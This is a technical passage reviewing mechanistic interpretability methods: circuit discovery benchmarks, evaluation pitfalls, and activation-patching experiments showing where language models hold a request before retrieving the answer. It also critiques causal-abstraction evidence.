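Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, although both overlapped heavily with circuits found by real patching. A circuit can contain most of the expected components and still perform poorly because it lacks a few.

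### Pruning before path patching

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) keeps exact path patching but applies it to fewer heads. It first removes unpromising heads using two pruning scores that take little compute. One uses a head's weights and activations. The other uses the difference between the head's activations on the two prompts, so a head that behaves identically on both scores near zero. It then runs path patching on every head that passes either test.

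This cut the number of heads by 56% on average, and path patching took 59% to 93% less computation. But the smaller search doesn't always find the same circuit. For the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 74% of the heads in the full search's circuit, and only 54% of the heads it returned belonged to that circuit. Averaged over five tasks and four models, its circuits restored 70% of the original performance, compared with 76% for the full search.

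### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares such methods on the same prompts and models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, rank a model's connections with each method, keep the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and patch all the others. At each size they calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

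where $m$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. One of their two summary scores, CMD, is the average distance between $f$ and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. These are the CMD scores on the name task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
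|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, though EAP beat it on some tasks, including the harder science questions in Llama. Exact patching scored surprisingly badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few prompts because it is so slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

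Newer methods compete with EAP-IG, but none has clearly replaced it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that includes several of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which matched EAP-IG on 11 of 16 small models with known circuits and came within one connection of it on the other five. About three quarters of EAP-IG's errors were connections it had missed, so a connection's absence from a discovered circuit is fairly weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

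The best method also depends on the purpose. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a variant of attribution patching designed to find faithful circuits. GIM's estimates for individual heads were less accurate than those from plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### Making scores comparable

Comparing results across models requires rescaling the layer numbers, since layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. Variengien and Winsor plot results by relative depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. This puts the graphs on a common scale, but it assumes that deeper models spread the same steps evenly over more layers, which may not be true.

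Models also differ in how confident they are without any intervention. Variengien and Winsor divide the answer's probability after a patch by the model's mean probability for the correct answer on that task. For accuracy, they set random guessing among the possible requests to 0 and the model's usual accuracy to 1. Consider two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability before the patch | 0.90 | 0.50 |
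| Strongest rival's probability before the patch | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Answer's probability after the patch | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Strongest rival's probability after the patch | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of the probability kept | 70% | 90% |
| Share of the logit difference kept | 40% | 93% |
| Correct answer still ranked first | yes | yes |

The experiment worked better in model A when measured by raw probability after the patch, but better in model B after normalisation. The logit difference makes the gap between them much wider, while accuracy shows no difference. None of these measures is wrong, but if a study used different measures for the two models, its result would depend on which one it chose for each. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference for MIB, following *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Variengien and Winsor use probability as their main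 measure and check it against the other two.

Tokenisation can change the task. Andersen and colleagues point out that GPT-2 treats the last two digits of a year as one token, while Qwen2.5 splits them into two. If a war began in 1741, GPT-2 has to predict a number above 41 in one step. Qwen first predicts only the tens digit, and a "4" may or may not lead to a valid year. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic task for this reason.

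The replacement activations must also be of the same kind. Some researchers patch from a second prompt, and others insert zeros or a component's average activation. When Mueller and colleagues used averages instead of a second prompt to choose EAP's connections in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. They evaluated every circuit by patching from a second prompt, so this comparison favours methods that chose connections the same way. In two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, however, Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and poorly with activations from other prompts.

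Researchers must also define a circuit the same way for every model. A circuit can be a set of particular connections, or a set of components with all their outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Selection effects and controls

Picking the best layer and reporting its score on the same prompts favours deep models. Suppose two models, one with 12 layers and one with 80, both have a true score of 60% at every layer, and each measurement is off by about 5 points at random. The highest measured score will average about 68% for the shallower model and 72% for the deeper one. If 70% counts as success, the deeper model will usually pass and the shallower one usually fail, although their true scores are the same. Errors in neighbouring layers are probably correlated,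 which would make the real gap smaller. Variengien and Winsor report the best layer's score and describe no separate set of prompts for choosing it. The bias hardly matters for scores near 100%, but it could matter for scores near a cut-off.

The remedy is to choose layers or heads on one set of prompt pairs and measure on another. MIB has separate data for discovery, tuning and testing, and a private test set. For the name task, the private set uses names that appear in none of the public data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a similar comparison, which gave four discovery methods the same 100 prompts and kept those prompts out of the evaluation.

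Random controls measure the score an arbitrary set of heads would get. Each control should contain the same fraction of the model's heads as the tested set, since 20 heads are 14% of the heads in GPT-2 small but under 2% in a model with 1,152. MIB's random circuits had CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75, where lower is better, so a score of 0.3 is clearly better than chance, though poor compared with EAP-IG's.

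Finally, patching can show how a model solves a task only if the model can solve it. Variengien and Winsor keep only combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%, which leaves 106. This filter is necessary, but it makes averages misleading, because small models are averaged over easy tasks only, while large models are averaged over hard ones as well. A fair comparison of sizes uses only the tasks that both small and large models can solve. In MIB, GPT-2 small answers 92% of the name prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so patching it is useful only for studying the first task.

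### Shared software and closed models

The same patching operation can require different code in each model family, because developers name and arrange the internal parts differently. TransformerLens, an early solution, reimplements each architecture in a common form. NNsight instead lets researchers read and change activations in the original implementation. *nnterp* (2025) adds a common set of names to NNsight, so that `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

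Such libraries also check for errors that are otherwise hard to notice. An update to the widely used Hugging Face transformers library changed the output of Qwen and Llama layers from a tuple, which holds several objects, to a single tensor. Old code that took the first item of the tuple could now take the first prompt in a batch instead. It would still produce numbers, and a researcher might mistake the result for a difference between model families. The automatic tests in *nnterp* detected the change on the first day.

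Large models need more memory than most research groups have. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that hosts open models and runs researchers' interventions on its own machines.

Outside researchers cannot run patching on models whose weights are private. Through the public interfaces, they can change the prompt and observe the output text and sometimes token probabilities, but they cannot copy the residual stream or compute gradients. Patching evidence for universality therefore comes almost entirely from open models, and only a closed model's developer, or someone with the same access, can check whether that model works the same way.

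## Patching the last token in 18 language models

Variengien and Winsor's main experiment is a single patch, repeated for every layer, task and model. In prompt 2, they replace the last token's residual stream after layer L with its value from prompt 1:

$$\mathcal{M}(x_2 \mid z_n^L \leftarrow z_n^L(x_1))$$

Here $x_1$ is the source, $x_2$ is the target and $n$ is the last position. The 18 models have between 125 million and 70 billion parameters and belong to four families: GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023), Falcon (2023) and Llama 2 (2023). Two of the Falcon models were further trained to follow instructions. The rest are base models, which only continue text.

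After the patch, the layers above L receive the last token's vector from prompt 1 and the vectors at all earlier positions from prompt 2. The patch removes whatever the last token had gathered from prompt 2 up to that layer, so the model can use information from that story only by reading it again from the earlier positions.

### The Cusco prompt at three depths

The source is the story about Christopher in Valencia, with a request for the city. The target is the story about Michael in Cusco, with a request for his job.

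A patch in an early layer leaves the answer at "architect". In the version of the task where every prompt ends with the same opening quotation mark, this happens because the two last tokens start out almost identical, and after a few layers the source's vector still contains little information about its question. The later layers then take the job request from the target prompt as usual.

Patching the middle layers changes the answer to "Cusco", an effect called request-patching. The later layers still have access to the target's own question, but it no longer determines the answer.

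A patch in a late layer produces "Valencia", because the source run has already retrieved its answer by that layer and the few remaining layers don't replace it.

The patch might not have produced the middle result. The model could have searched the story while processing the question's tokens, then passed the answer to the last token. In that case the output would have jumped straight from "architect" to "Valencia". The patch could also have produced nonsense, since a model in normal operation never combines the last token of one prompt with the earlier positions of another.

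### Pythia-2.8b

Variengien and Winsor illustrate the pattern with Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, on the version with the uniform ending. Patches before layer 13 left the target's answer at 100% of its normal probability. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's request in the target's context as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. With patches after layer 27, the source's own answer received more than 80% of the normal probability.

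Even when a patched model is fully accurate, it can give the right answer a lower probability than it does when answering normally. In one comparison, Variengien and Winsor copied requests for the main character's name into prompts that asked for the season. Pythia-2.8b gave the right name an average probability of 0.69, compared with 0.85 when it answered the source prompts normally. The probability of the season fell from 0.51 to almost zero.

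The first transition is much sharper than the second. Accuracy on the source's request jumps from chance to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that attention copies an already processed request to the last token at this point. The second transition takes roughly ten layers. The averages can't show whether the change is gradual on each prompt or abrupt at a layer that differs between prompts.

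### The limit layers

To compare this pattern across models, Variengien and Winsor reduce each set of curves to three layers. Let $\tilde{p}_L(t)$ be the normalised probability of token $t$ after a patch at layer $L$. Then

$$L_1 = \max\{L : \tilde{p}_L(R_2(C_2)) > 0.8\}$$

$$L_2 = \arg\max_L \; \tilde{p}_L(R_1(C_2))$$

$$L_3 = \min\{L : \tilde{p}_L(R_1(C_1)) > 0.8\}$$

$L_1$ is the last layer where the patch leaves the answer essentially unchanged, $L_2$ is the layer where request-patching works best, and $L_3$ is the first layer where the patch carries over the source's answer. In Pythia-2.8b, these are layers 13, 16 and 27.

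These definitions correct a mistake in the published text, which swaps the answer tokens for $L_1$ and $L_3$. The published version would place $L_1$ at the end of the network and $L_3$ at the beginning. The corrected version matches the paper's results and Alexandre Variengien's description in a post about the work.

Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that the 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one would push $L_1$ down and $L_3$ up in every model. $L_2$ needs no threshold, but its location means little without the score at that layer, because every curve has a highest point even when the patch works badly at every layer.

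Variengien describes $L_2$ only as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer, because none of the three layers marks where the model does the underlying computation.

### How often request-patching works

In 98 of the 106 model-task pairs, patching at $L_2$ gave R1(C2) at least 70% of the normal probability. According to Variengien's post, 56 of the pairs exceeded 90%. The effect appeared in every model, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, but the count excludes tasks on which the unpatched model was less than 70% accurate.

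How hard it is to reach the 70% threshold depends on what counts as zero. The question-answering tasks have three possible questions, so about a third of random pairs ask the same one, and in those pairs even a patch with no effect produces R1(C2). The paper describes the score as the probability divided by its normal value. If it is calculated that way, a patch with no effect would score about 33%, and a score of 70% would require success on only 55% of the pairs with different questions. The post describes a fairer scale, on which zero is the probability that the model would give the answer if it responded to a random question. On that scale, a score of 70% requires success on roughly 70% of the pairs with different questions.

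The patch works at a fairly consistent depth. On the question-answering task with the uniform ending, Variengien and Winsor found that every model had a span of layers, between 40% and 80% of the way through, where R1(C2) exceeded 80% of normal. The span appeared to be the same in the base and instruction-tuned Falcon models. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning affects a model's internals only superficially, but two models can use the same layers to do different things.

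Within a model, $L_2$ also occurs at similar layers for most tasks, whether the context is a story, a recipe or a piece of code. This is the main evidence that the model's organisation is common across tasks. It is stronger evidence than the success rate alone, because patching could have worked on every task but at unrelated layers.

### Moving a request between prompt formats

In one task, the question comes before the story in some prompts and after it in others. Request-patching worked here too, including from a question-first prompt into a question-last one.

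This matters because a model that sees the question first can mark the matching item as it reads, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found with lists. The last token would then only need to carry an instruction such as "fetch the marked item", which would fail in a prompt that puts the question last, where no item is marked. A successful patch means the vector specifies the city in a form that works on an unmarked story. It also rules out simpler explanations, such as a vector that depends on how far back the question was. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the vector represents the meaning of the question rather than surface features of the text.

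The evidence is weaker because the score averages over all combinations of formats. A third of the prompts put the question first, so about four in nine pairs cross from one order to the other. If all of those failed, the average couldn't exceed about 56%, which is below the 70% threshold. But each direction accounts for only about two in nine pairs, so the score could still reach 78% if every patch in one direction failed.

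A weak direction is a real possibility, given that Sen Sharma and colleagues had almost no success with question-first lists. However, they replaced only the query vectors of selected heads, whereas Variengien and Winsor replaced everything at the last token, including any pointer to an item the model had already marked. This difference could explain why one method failed where the other worked, though nobody seems to have run both on the same prompts.

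When the question came last, Sen Sharma and colleagues could move requests between languages and list formats, which supports the idea that the model represents what the requests mean. The heads they had identified using object categories succeeded on 86% of object-category requests but only 4% of requests for a word that rhymes, so these heads evidently don't handle every kind of request.

### Factual recall

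Suppose the source prompt in a factual-recall task asks for Muhammad Ali's continent and the target prompt asks for Fela Kuti's country. Request-patching at a middle layer should change the target's answer from "Nigeria" to "Africa", because it transfers the requested relation (continent) but leaves the person (Fela Kuti) unchanged.

This fits the order Geva and colleagues found, in which the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. Their experiment blocked attention, which tests whether a flow of information is necessary, while patching tests whether the vector is sufficient. The two experiments also used different facts, so their agreement doesn't depend on one dataset. The results leave open whether looking up a fact in the weights and searching a text involve the same late computation.

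### Why induction is an exception

Variengien and Winsor found shortfalls only on induction, mainly in large models. Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads suggests that request-patching should work well on this task. If the first half of a pair reaches the last token in one layer and the heads retrieve its partner in a later one, a patch between those layers should replace the request without disrupting the search.

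In a small example from Variengien's post, the source prompt pairs A with Z and B with K, and the model must give B's partner. The target prompt pairs B with 3 and C with E, and the model must give C's partner. After the source's last-token vector is copied into the target, the model outputs "3", B's partner in the target. Hendel, Geva and Globerson had shown in 2023 that a vector from a prompt full of examples can carry a task, such as naming the colour of a fruit. If the copied vector had carried only the task of repeating earlier pairs, the answer would have remained "E". The vector must therefore have specified which item to look up.

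Variengien and Winsor suggest that the task is too easy for the large models. Copying the first half and finding its partner can each take a single layer, and a large model has enough heads to do both several times. This repetition would make the patch fail. In a hypothetical model, one set of heads might copy the request at layer 5 and find the answer at layer 8, while a second set does the same at layers 9 and 12.

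- A patch after layer 6 gives the first set the source's request, but the second set later copies the target's request from the prompt. The two sets retrieve different answers.
- A patch after layer 10 arrives when the first set has already found the source's answer. The second set then applies the source's request to the target.

Variengien and Winsor hypothesize, but didn't test, that both sets of heads work in two steps and that no single layer separates request from retrieval for both at once. One could test this by disabling one set and checking whether request-patching improves. If the hypothesis is right, the exception shows that a low patching score doesn't rule out a two-step computation.

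In most models, $L_2$ is also earlier for induction than for the other tasks. This makes sense if the model only has to copy a string and doesn't have to interpret a question.

### Llama 2 70B

Llama 2 70B, the largest model, breaks that pattern. Its $L_2$ falls between layers 39 and 43 for every task, near the middle of its 80 layers. Variengien and Winsor plotted factual recall, translation and induction separately, and the best layer was 42 for all three. The first and third limit layers also cluster near the middle, so the model seems to switch from one outcome to the next within a few layers.

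Variengien and Winsor tested only one model as large as Llama 2 70B, so they don't settle on a cause for this result. Larger models may organise retrieval more cleanly, but Falcon 40B, the next largest model, has limit layers as spread out as those of smaller models. Llama 2 70B also differs from Falcon 40B in architecture as well as size. The result is also a little hard to reconcile with their explanation of induction, which places the redundant copying and searching in early layers.

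### The same patch in newer models

All 18 models are old by late-2026 standards. The closest follow-ups apply the same patch to newer models but use their own tasks instead of ORION.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, released in 2024. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the last token accumulated the information needed for retrieval at layers 16 to 18, before the retrieved answer appeared. The last layer before retrieval differed between models but was the same across tasks within each model. This consistency resembles that of Llama 2 70B, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks are much more alike than stories, code and translation.

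Newer evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked questions about three objects in a row, such as the colour of a square next to another one. They patched the last token in five models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and found three phases in each. In the middle phase, the model named the object in the target image that was in the same position as the answer in the source image.

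*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates this outcome from request-patching. Each image is a strip of panels that each contain a shape and a letter. Suppose the source prompt asks for the letter inside the star, which is in panel 4 of the source image, and the target prompt asks about a heart. If the patch carries the request, Qwen3-VL-8B should output the letter inside the target image's star. If the patch carries the result of a search, the model should output the letter in the target image's panel 4, whatever shape is there.

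The model did the latter at layers 23 to 29. It gave the letter inside the target's star in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. Gandikota and colleagues found the request earlier, at the word "star" in the question. When they replaced the query vectors of eight heads there, the model gave the letter inside the target's star in 81% of cases. This model matches the request against the image before the last token becomes involved.

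| Model | Target's own answer | Middle outcome | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b, stories | before layer 13 | layers 15–16: source's request answered in the target's story | after layer 27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, coloured squares | layers 0–19 | layers 20–22: item at the source's location | layers 23–27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, panels | up to layer 20 | layers 23–29: item at the source's location | from layer 30 |

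The three-phase profile recurs in models from 2025, but the middle phase can have different contents. Pythia's result can't be explained by a stored location, because ORION's stories introduce their details in varying order. A pointer to a place in the story would often have led to the wrong item, yet Pythia's accuracy at layers 15 and 16 was almost normal. The difference could come from the models, or from the use of images in which every panel has a fixed place.

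*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a text-only model from 2025. Two groups of layers in the second half of the network were both necessary and sufficient for extracting an entity from the context, while the first half contributed only indirectly. This supports late retrieval and tests necessity, which a successful patch does not, but it covers only one model and one kind of task. None of these follow-ups covers as wide a range of domains as ORION, so the claim that models use the same organisation for stories, code and translation still depends mostly on evidence from models from 2023 and earlier.

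## Does the two-step account pass stricter tests?

Request-patching confirms one prediction of the two-step account in most of the models and tasks that Variengien and Winsor studied. A stricter test compares the network with all of the account's predictions. A further question is whether a different mechanism could produce the same outputs.

### The account as a causal model

Variengien and Winsor made the full comparison with a framework called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the framework as a common language for interpretability research and a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings. A researcher proposes a causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables, and specifies which activations in the network correspond to each variable. If the proposal is right, swapping a variable between two runs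 of the algorithm changes the answer in the same way as swapping the corresponding activations between two runs of the network:

$$\mathcal{M}(x_2 \mid A \leftarrow A(x_1)) = \mathcal{H}(x_2 \mid X \leftarrow X(x_1))$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model, $X$ is one of its variables and $A$ is the matching set of activations. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the causal model and the language model give the same output.

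An alignment matches the causal model's variables to the network's activations. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an alignment divides the network's internal variables into one group for each variable of the causal model, plus a group of leftovers, and gives a rule for reading each causal variable's value from its group. Without an alignment, we wouldn't know where the network represents anything, even if the network and the causal model agreed under interventions.

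For ORION the causal model is tiny. It takes a request and a context, applies one to the other and outputs R(C). The alignment uses the three limit layers. These are its predictions when the source is the Valencia prompt and the target is the Cusco prompt:

| Activations copied | Variable | Predicted answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token after $L_1$ | A dummy variable that affects nothing | R2(C2) | architect |
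| Last token after $L_2$ | Request | R1(C2) | Cusco |
| Last token after $L_3$ | Output | R1(C1) | Valencia |
| Earlier positions after $L_2$ | Context | R2(C1) | veterinarian |

The last row needs no experiment of its own. Copying the earlier positions from prompt 1 into prompt 2 puts the network in the same state as copying the last token from prompt 2 into prompt 1, so it is request-patching with the prompts exchanged. Variengien and Winsor therefore average over the other three:

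$$\mathrm{IIA} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ [\hat{y}_{L_1} = R_2(C_2)] + [\hat{y}_{L_2} = R_1(C_2)] + [\hat{y}_{L_3} = R_1(C_1)] \Big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_L$ is the model's answer to prompt 2 after its last-token vector at layer $L$ is replaced with the one from prompt 1. Each inner bracket is 1 if its equation holds and 0 otherwise. The printed formula mistakenly swaps the answer tokens of the early and late terms, as do the definitions of the limit layers.

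The equal weights are deliberate. The standard definition averages over every combination of swaps, but swapping the output hides the effect of any earlier swap. Leaving the context aside, four of the seven combinations of the three swaps include the output, so the standard average would in effect count the least interesting experiment four times.

Variengien and Winsor rescale the result so that 0% matches random guessing and 100% matches the model's usual accuracy. On this scale, 91 of the 106 model-task pairs scored above 85%. They conclude that the causal model faithfully describes the networks' internal computation.

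### What a score of 85% requires

The score supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Suppose the early and late terms both equal 1, and call the middle term $m$. Then

$$\frac{1 + m + 1}{3} = 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 0.55$$

Only the middle term tests the account, and a model would still score 0.67 if request-patching did no better than guessing. With three possible questions, guessing succeeds a third of the time, so $m = 0.55$ means about 70 successes in 100 patches, which is respectable but weaker than "85%" implies.

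The early and late terms are also almost guaranteed to be high, because $L_1$ and $L_3$ are layers where the expected answer has more than 80% of its normal probability. Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that a stricter threshold would raise the score but make those two parts of the test trivial. In their main experiment, 98 pairs kept at least 70% of the normal probability at $L_2$. This count is better evidence because it measures only the middle outcome.

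Both figures share a statistical weakness. Variengien and Winsor computed the accuracy from the same patches they had used to choose the layers, 100 for each model and task. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as estimates of an average over all possible prompts and swaps, and gives a standard bound on their error:

$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

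For $n = 100$ and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is 14 percentage points either way. If the researcher will pick the best of a model's 32 layers, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the margin grows to 19 points. These margins are worst cases. If all 100 patches succeed at the chosen layer, an exact calculation puts the true rate above 93% even after allowing for the choice among 32 layers, but a measured rate of 70% leaves much more uncertainty.

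Asiaee also points out that a score is meaningful only for the mix of interventions used to compute it. The causal model's 85% comes from a mix in which two thirds of the swaps are easy.

An average can also hide which inputs a causal model fits. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 small model to compute the logical formula $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$. One place in the network seemed to represent the formula's final value, with an accuracy of about 0.78. They then swapped the activation at that place between pairs of inputs and checked which pairs gave the predicted result in both directions. The large group of inputs that passed were mostly cases where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false. In those cases the formula's value is $o_3$, so an activation that tracks only $o_3$ looks like one that tracks the whole formula.

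The same could happen with request-patching. A middling score might mean that every request transfers some of the time, in which case the causal model is roughly right. It might also mean that requests for a city always transfer and requests for a job never do, in which case the causal model is wrong about a whole class of prompts. Sorting ORION's prompt pairs in this way would show which is true.

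### Rival explanations of request-patching

Part of the three-phase pattern follows from how transformers work. When the prompts all end the same way, a very early patch changes almost nothing. A patch after the final layer must reproduce the source's answer, because the prediction depends only on the last token's vector. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the first of these effects to check their method. As they expected, patches at early layers in their copying task never transferred the source's answer.

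The usual reply is that the architecture determines what happens at the two ends but not in the middle, since a model that had already searched the story would have no "Cusco" phase.

But a subtler version of this objection is harder to answer. An attention head computes its query before it reads anything. If a head at the last token fetches "Cusco" *because* the question was about a city, some information about the question must already be at that token. So in any model that retrieves at the last token, the request comes before the answer within each head. However, attention doesn't guarantee that there is a single layer at which the request has arrived for all the important heads and none of them has retrieved much yet. The two-step account's substantive claim is that such a layer exists for most tasks, though large models seem to lack one on the induction task.

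ORION splits every prompt into a request and a context, and Variengien and Winsor say they chose tasks with intermediate variables that models probably keep separate. This may partly explain why the models appear to split the prompts too. But the format only guarantees that "Cusco" is the right answer to the mixed prompt, not that a patched model will produce it. In large models, patching worked worst on the induction task, which separates context and request as cleanly as any other.

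The objection does limit the scope of the claim, because the results don't cover requests that have no meaning without the text before them. If a follow-up question such as "And the other one?" were moved to another story, nobody could say what the right answer should be.

The 106 pairs leave out tasks that a model often fails. Excluding them could favour the two-step account if models that retrieve in some other way also tend to make more mistakes. High accuracy doesn't by itself imply request-patching, though, since a model could also be accurate by searching early. Because of the exclusion, the finding applies to successful retrieval and is little evidence of what a model does when it retrieves badly.

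Patching a whole vector copies everything in it. Besides the request, the last token's vector may hold the expected format of the answer, a guess based on the question alone, or information left over from the source story. Whole-vector patching can't show which part matters. The best reply is that the two-step account doesn't depend on which part it is. To produce "Cusco" from a story that wasn't in the source run, the vector must contain enough information to pick out the right item in that story, and its other contents must not interfere. Whether the useful part is a description, a position or a pointer is a separate question.

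A patched network is in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, so it might reach the right output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises the dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching *part* of a vector can work by activating a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. Grant and colleagues found that patched activations often differ from natural ones, though the difference isn't always harmful.

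*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measured a related problem in circuit discovery. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive inputs they would not normally get. On four language-model tasks, scoring circuits this way gave the higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 13% to 24% of comparisons between circuits of equal size, depending on the discovery method. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

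Request-patching replaces one vector and cuts no connections, so it changes the network's inputs less drastically. Variengien and Winsor also tested its effects directly in Pythia-2.8b. They patched requests for a name into prompts that asked about the season, then compared the results with reference prompts that asked for the name in the same stories. After the patch, the later attention heads attended to the name about 7% less than in the reference prompts, and their direct effect on the answer was about 11% weaker. The MLPs' direct effect was about 5% stronger. The model therefore seems to answer a patched request in much the same way as a real one, though the test covered only one model and one kind of story.

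None of these explanations predicts that a middle-layer patch will produce "Cusco" at close to normal accuracy. The argument about attention heads comes closest, because it implies that the request reaches the last token at some point, but not that the handover is clean. These explanations also don't predict that the best layer to patch will be similar for stories, recipes and code in the same model. The case for the two-step account depends on these two findings.

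### Can a flexible alignment match anything?

Some critics doubt causal abstraction as a whole. ORION's alignment uses a trivial rule for reading a variable off the network, taking the entire vector as the request. Other researchers train the rule, often with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. In principle, the learned rule could be any reversible function.

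Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The theorem's most important conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then, in effect, identify the inputs involved in a swap and select a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer.

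Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the task of completing a sentence with the name that isn't repeated. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names occurred in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a small neural network as the map, they reached perfect accuracy on Pythia models with *random* weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. The neural network map failed on test prompts with names that hadn't occurred in training, which suggests that it had memorised its examples.

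The theorem does little to undermine request-patching, because Variengien and Winsor did not train a map. They copied the vector unchanged and chose only the layers. A 32-layer model has 32 candidates for $L_2$, and none of them would make an untrained network answer "Cusco". But the result is coarse, because copying the whole vector can't separate the request from anything else in it. Once a researcher learns a smaller subspace to find out what the vector carries, the objection applies again, and tests on unfamiliar names or stories become essential.

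### How many explanations fit?

A causal model can pass every test even when other models pass them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. They also tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, at a total of 159 combinations of location in the network and mapping.

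The median number of perfect matches between algorithms and networks rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but Méloux and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the problem of multiple explanations disappears in large models.

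This objection does apply to whole-vector patching. Consider two ways a model might handle the Cusco story:

- While reading, it marks "Cusco" as a city, "Michael" as a name and "architect" as a job. The last token later asks for whatever is marked as a city.
- It marks nothing in advance. Late layers compare the request with the story and work out which word is the city.

Both algorithms predict "architect", "Cusco" and "Valencia" for the early, middle and late patches, so the accuracy score can't distinguish them. They differ in an important respect, which is how much of the computation happens before the model processes the question. The patching results support a family of algorithms in which, at some layer, the last token specifies what to find and the answer still depends on the story.

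Different prompts may also use different members of that family. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that one circuit can combine the mechanisms for two tasks and still score about as well as a separate circuit for each. It also found that circuits for variants of the same task sometimes share few connections and work poorly on each other's prompts. A high score on a task is therefore weak evidence that a single mechanism handles all of it. Variengien and Winsor themselves found that the components delivering the answer in Pythia-2.8b vary from prompt to prompt.

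Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict or control what a model does. By that standard, the two-step account should help predict or control model behavior on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables can predict a model's mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used causal models that earlier studies had already checked on ordinary prompts. Their most successful method works like this:

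1. Find the activations that represent a key variable, using prompts the model answers correctly.
2. Take a new prompt of an unfamiliar kind and copy its value of that variable into several of the known prompts.
3. Check whether the outputs are what the causal model predicts. The more often they are, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

On the scale used to score the predictions, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the language of the names lowered Llama's accuracy on the repeated-name task from 98% to 83%. The method scored 0.997 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while the best score from the model's confidence was 0.767. The method scored highest on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

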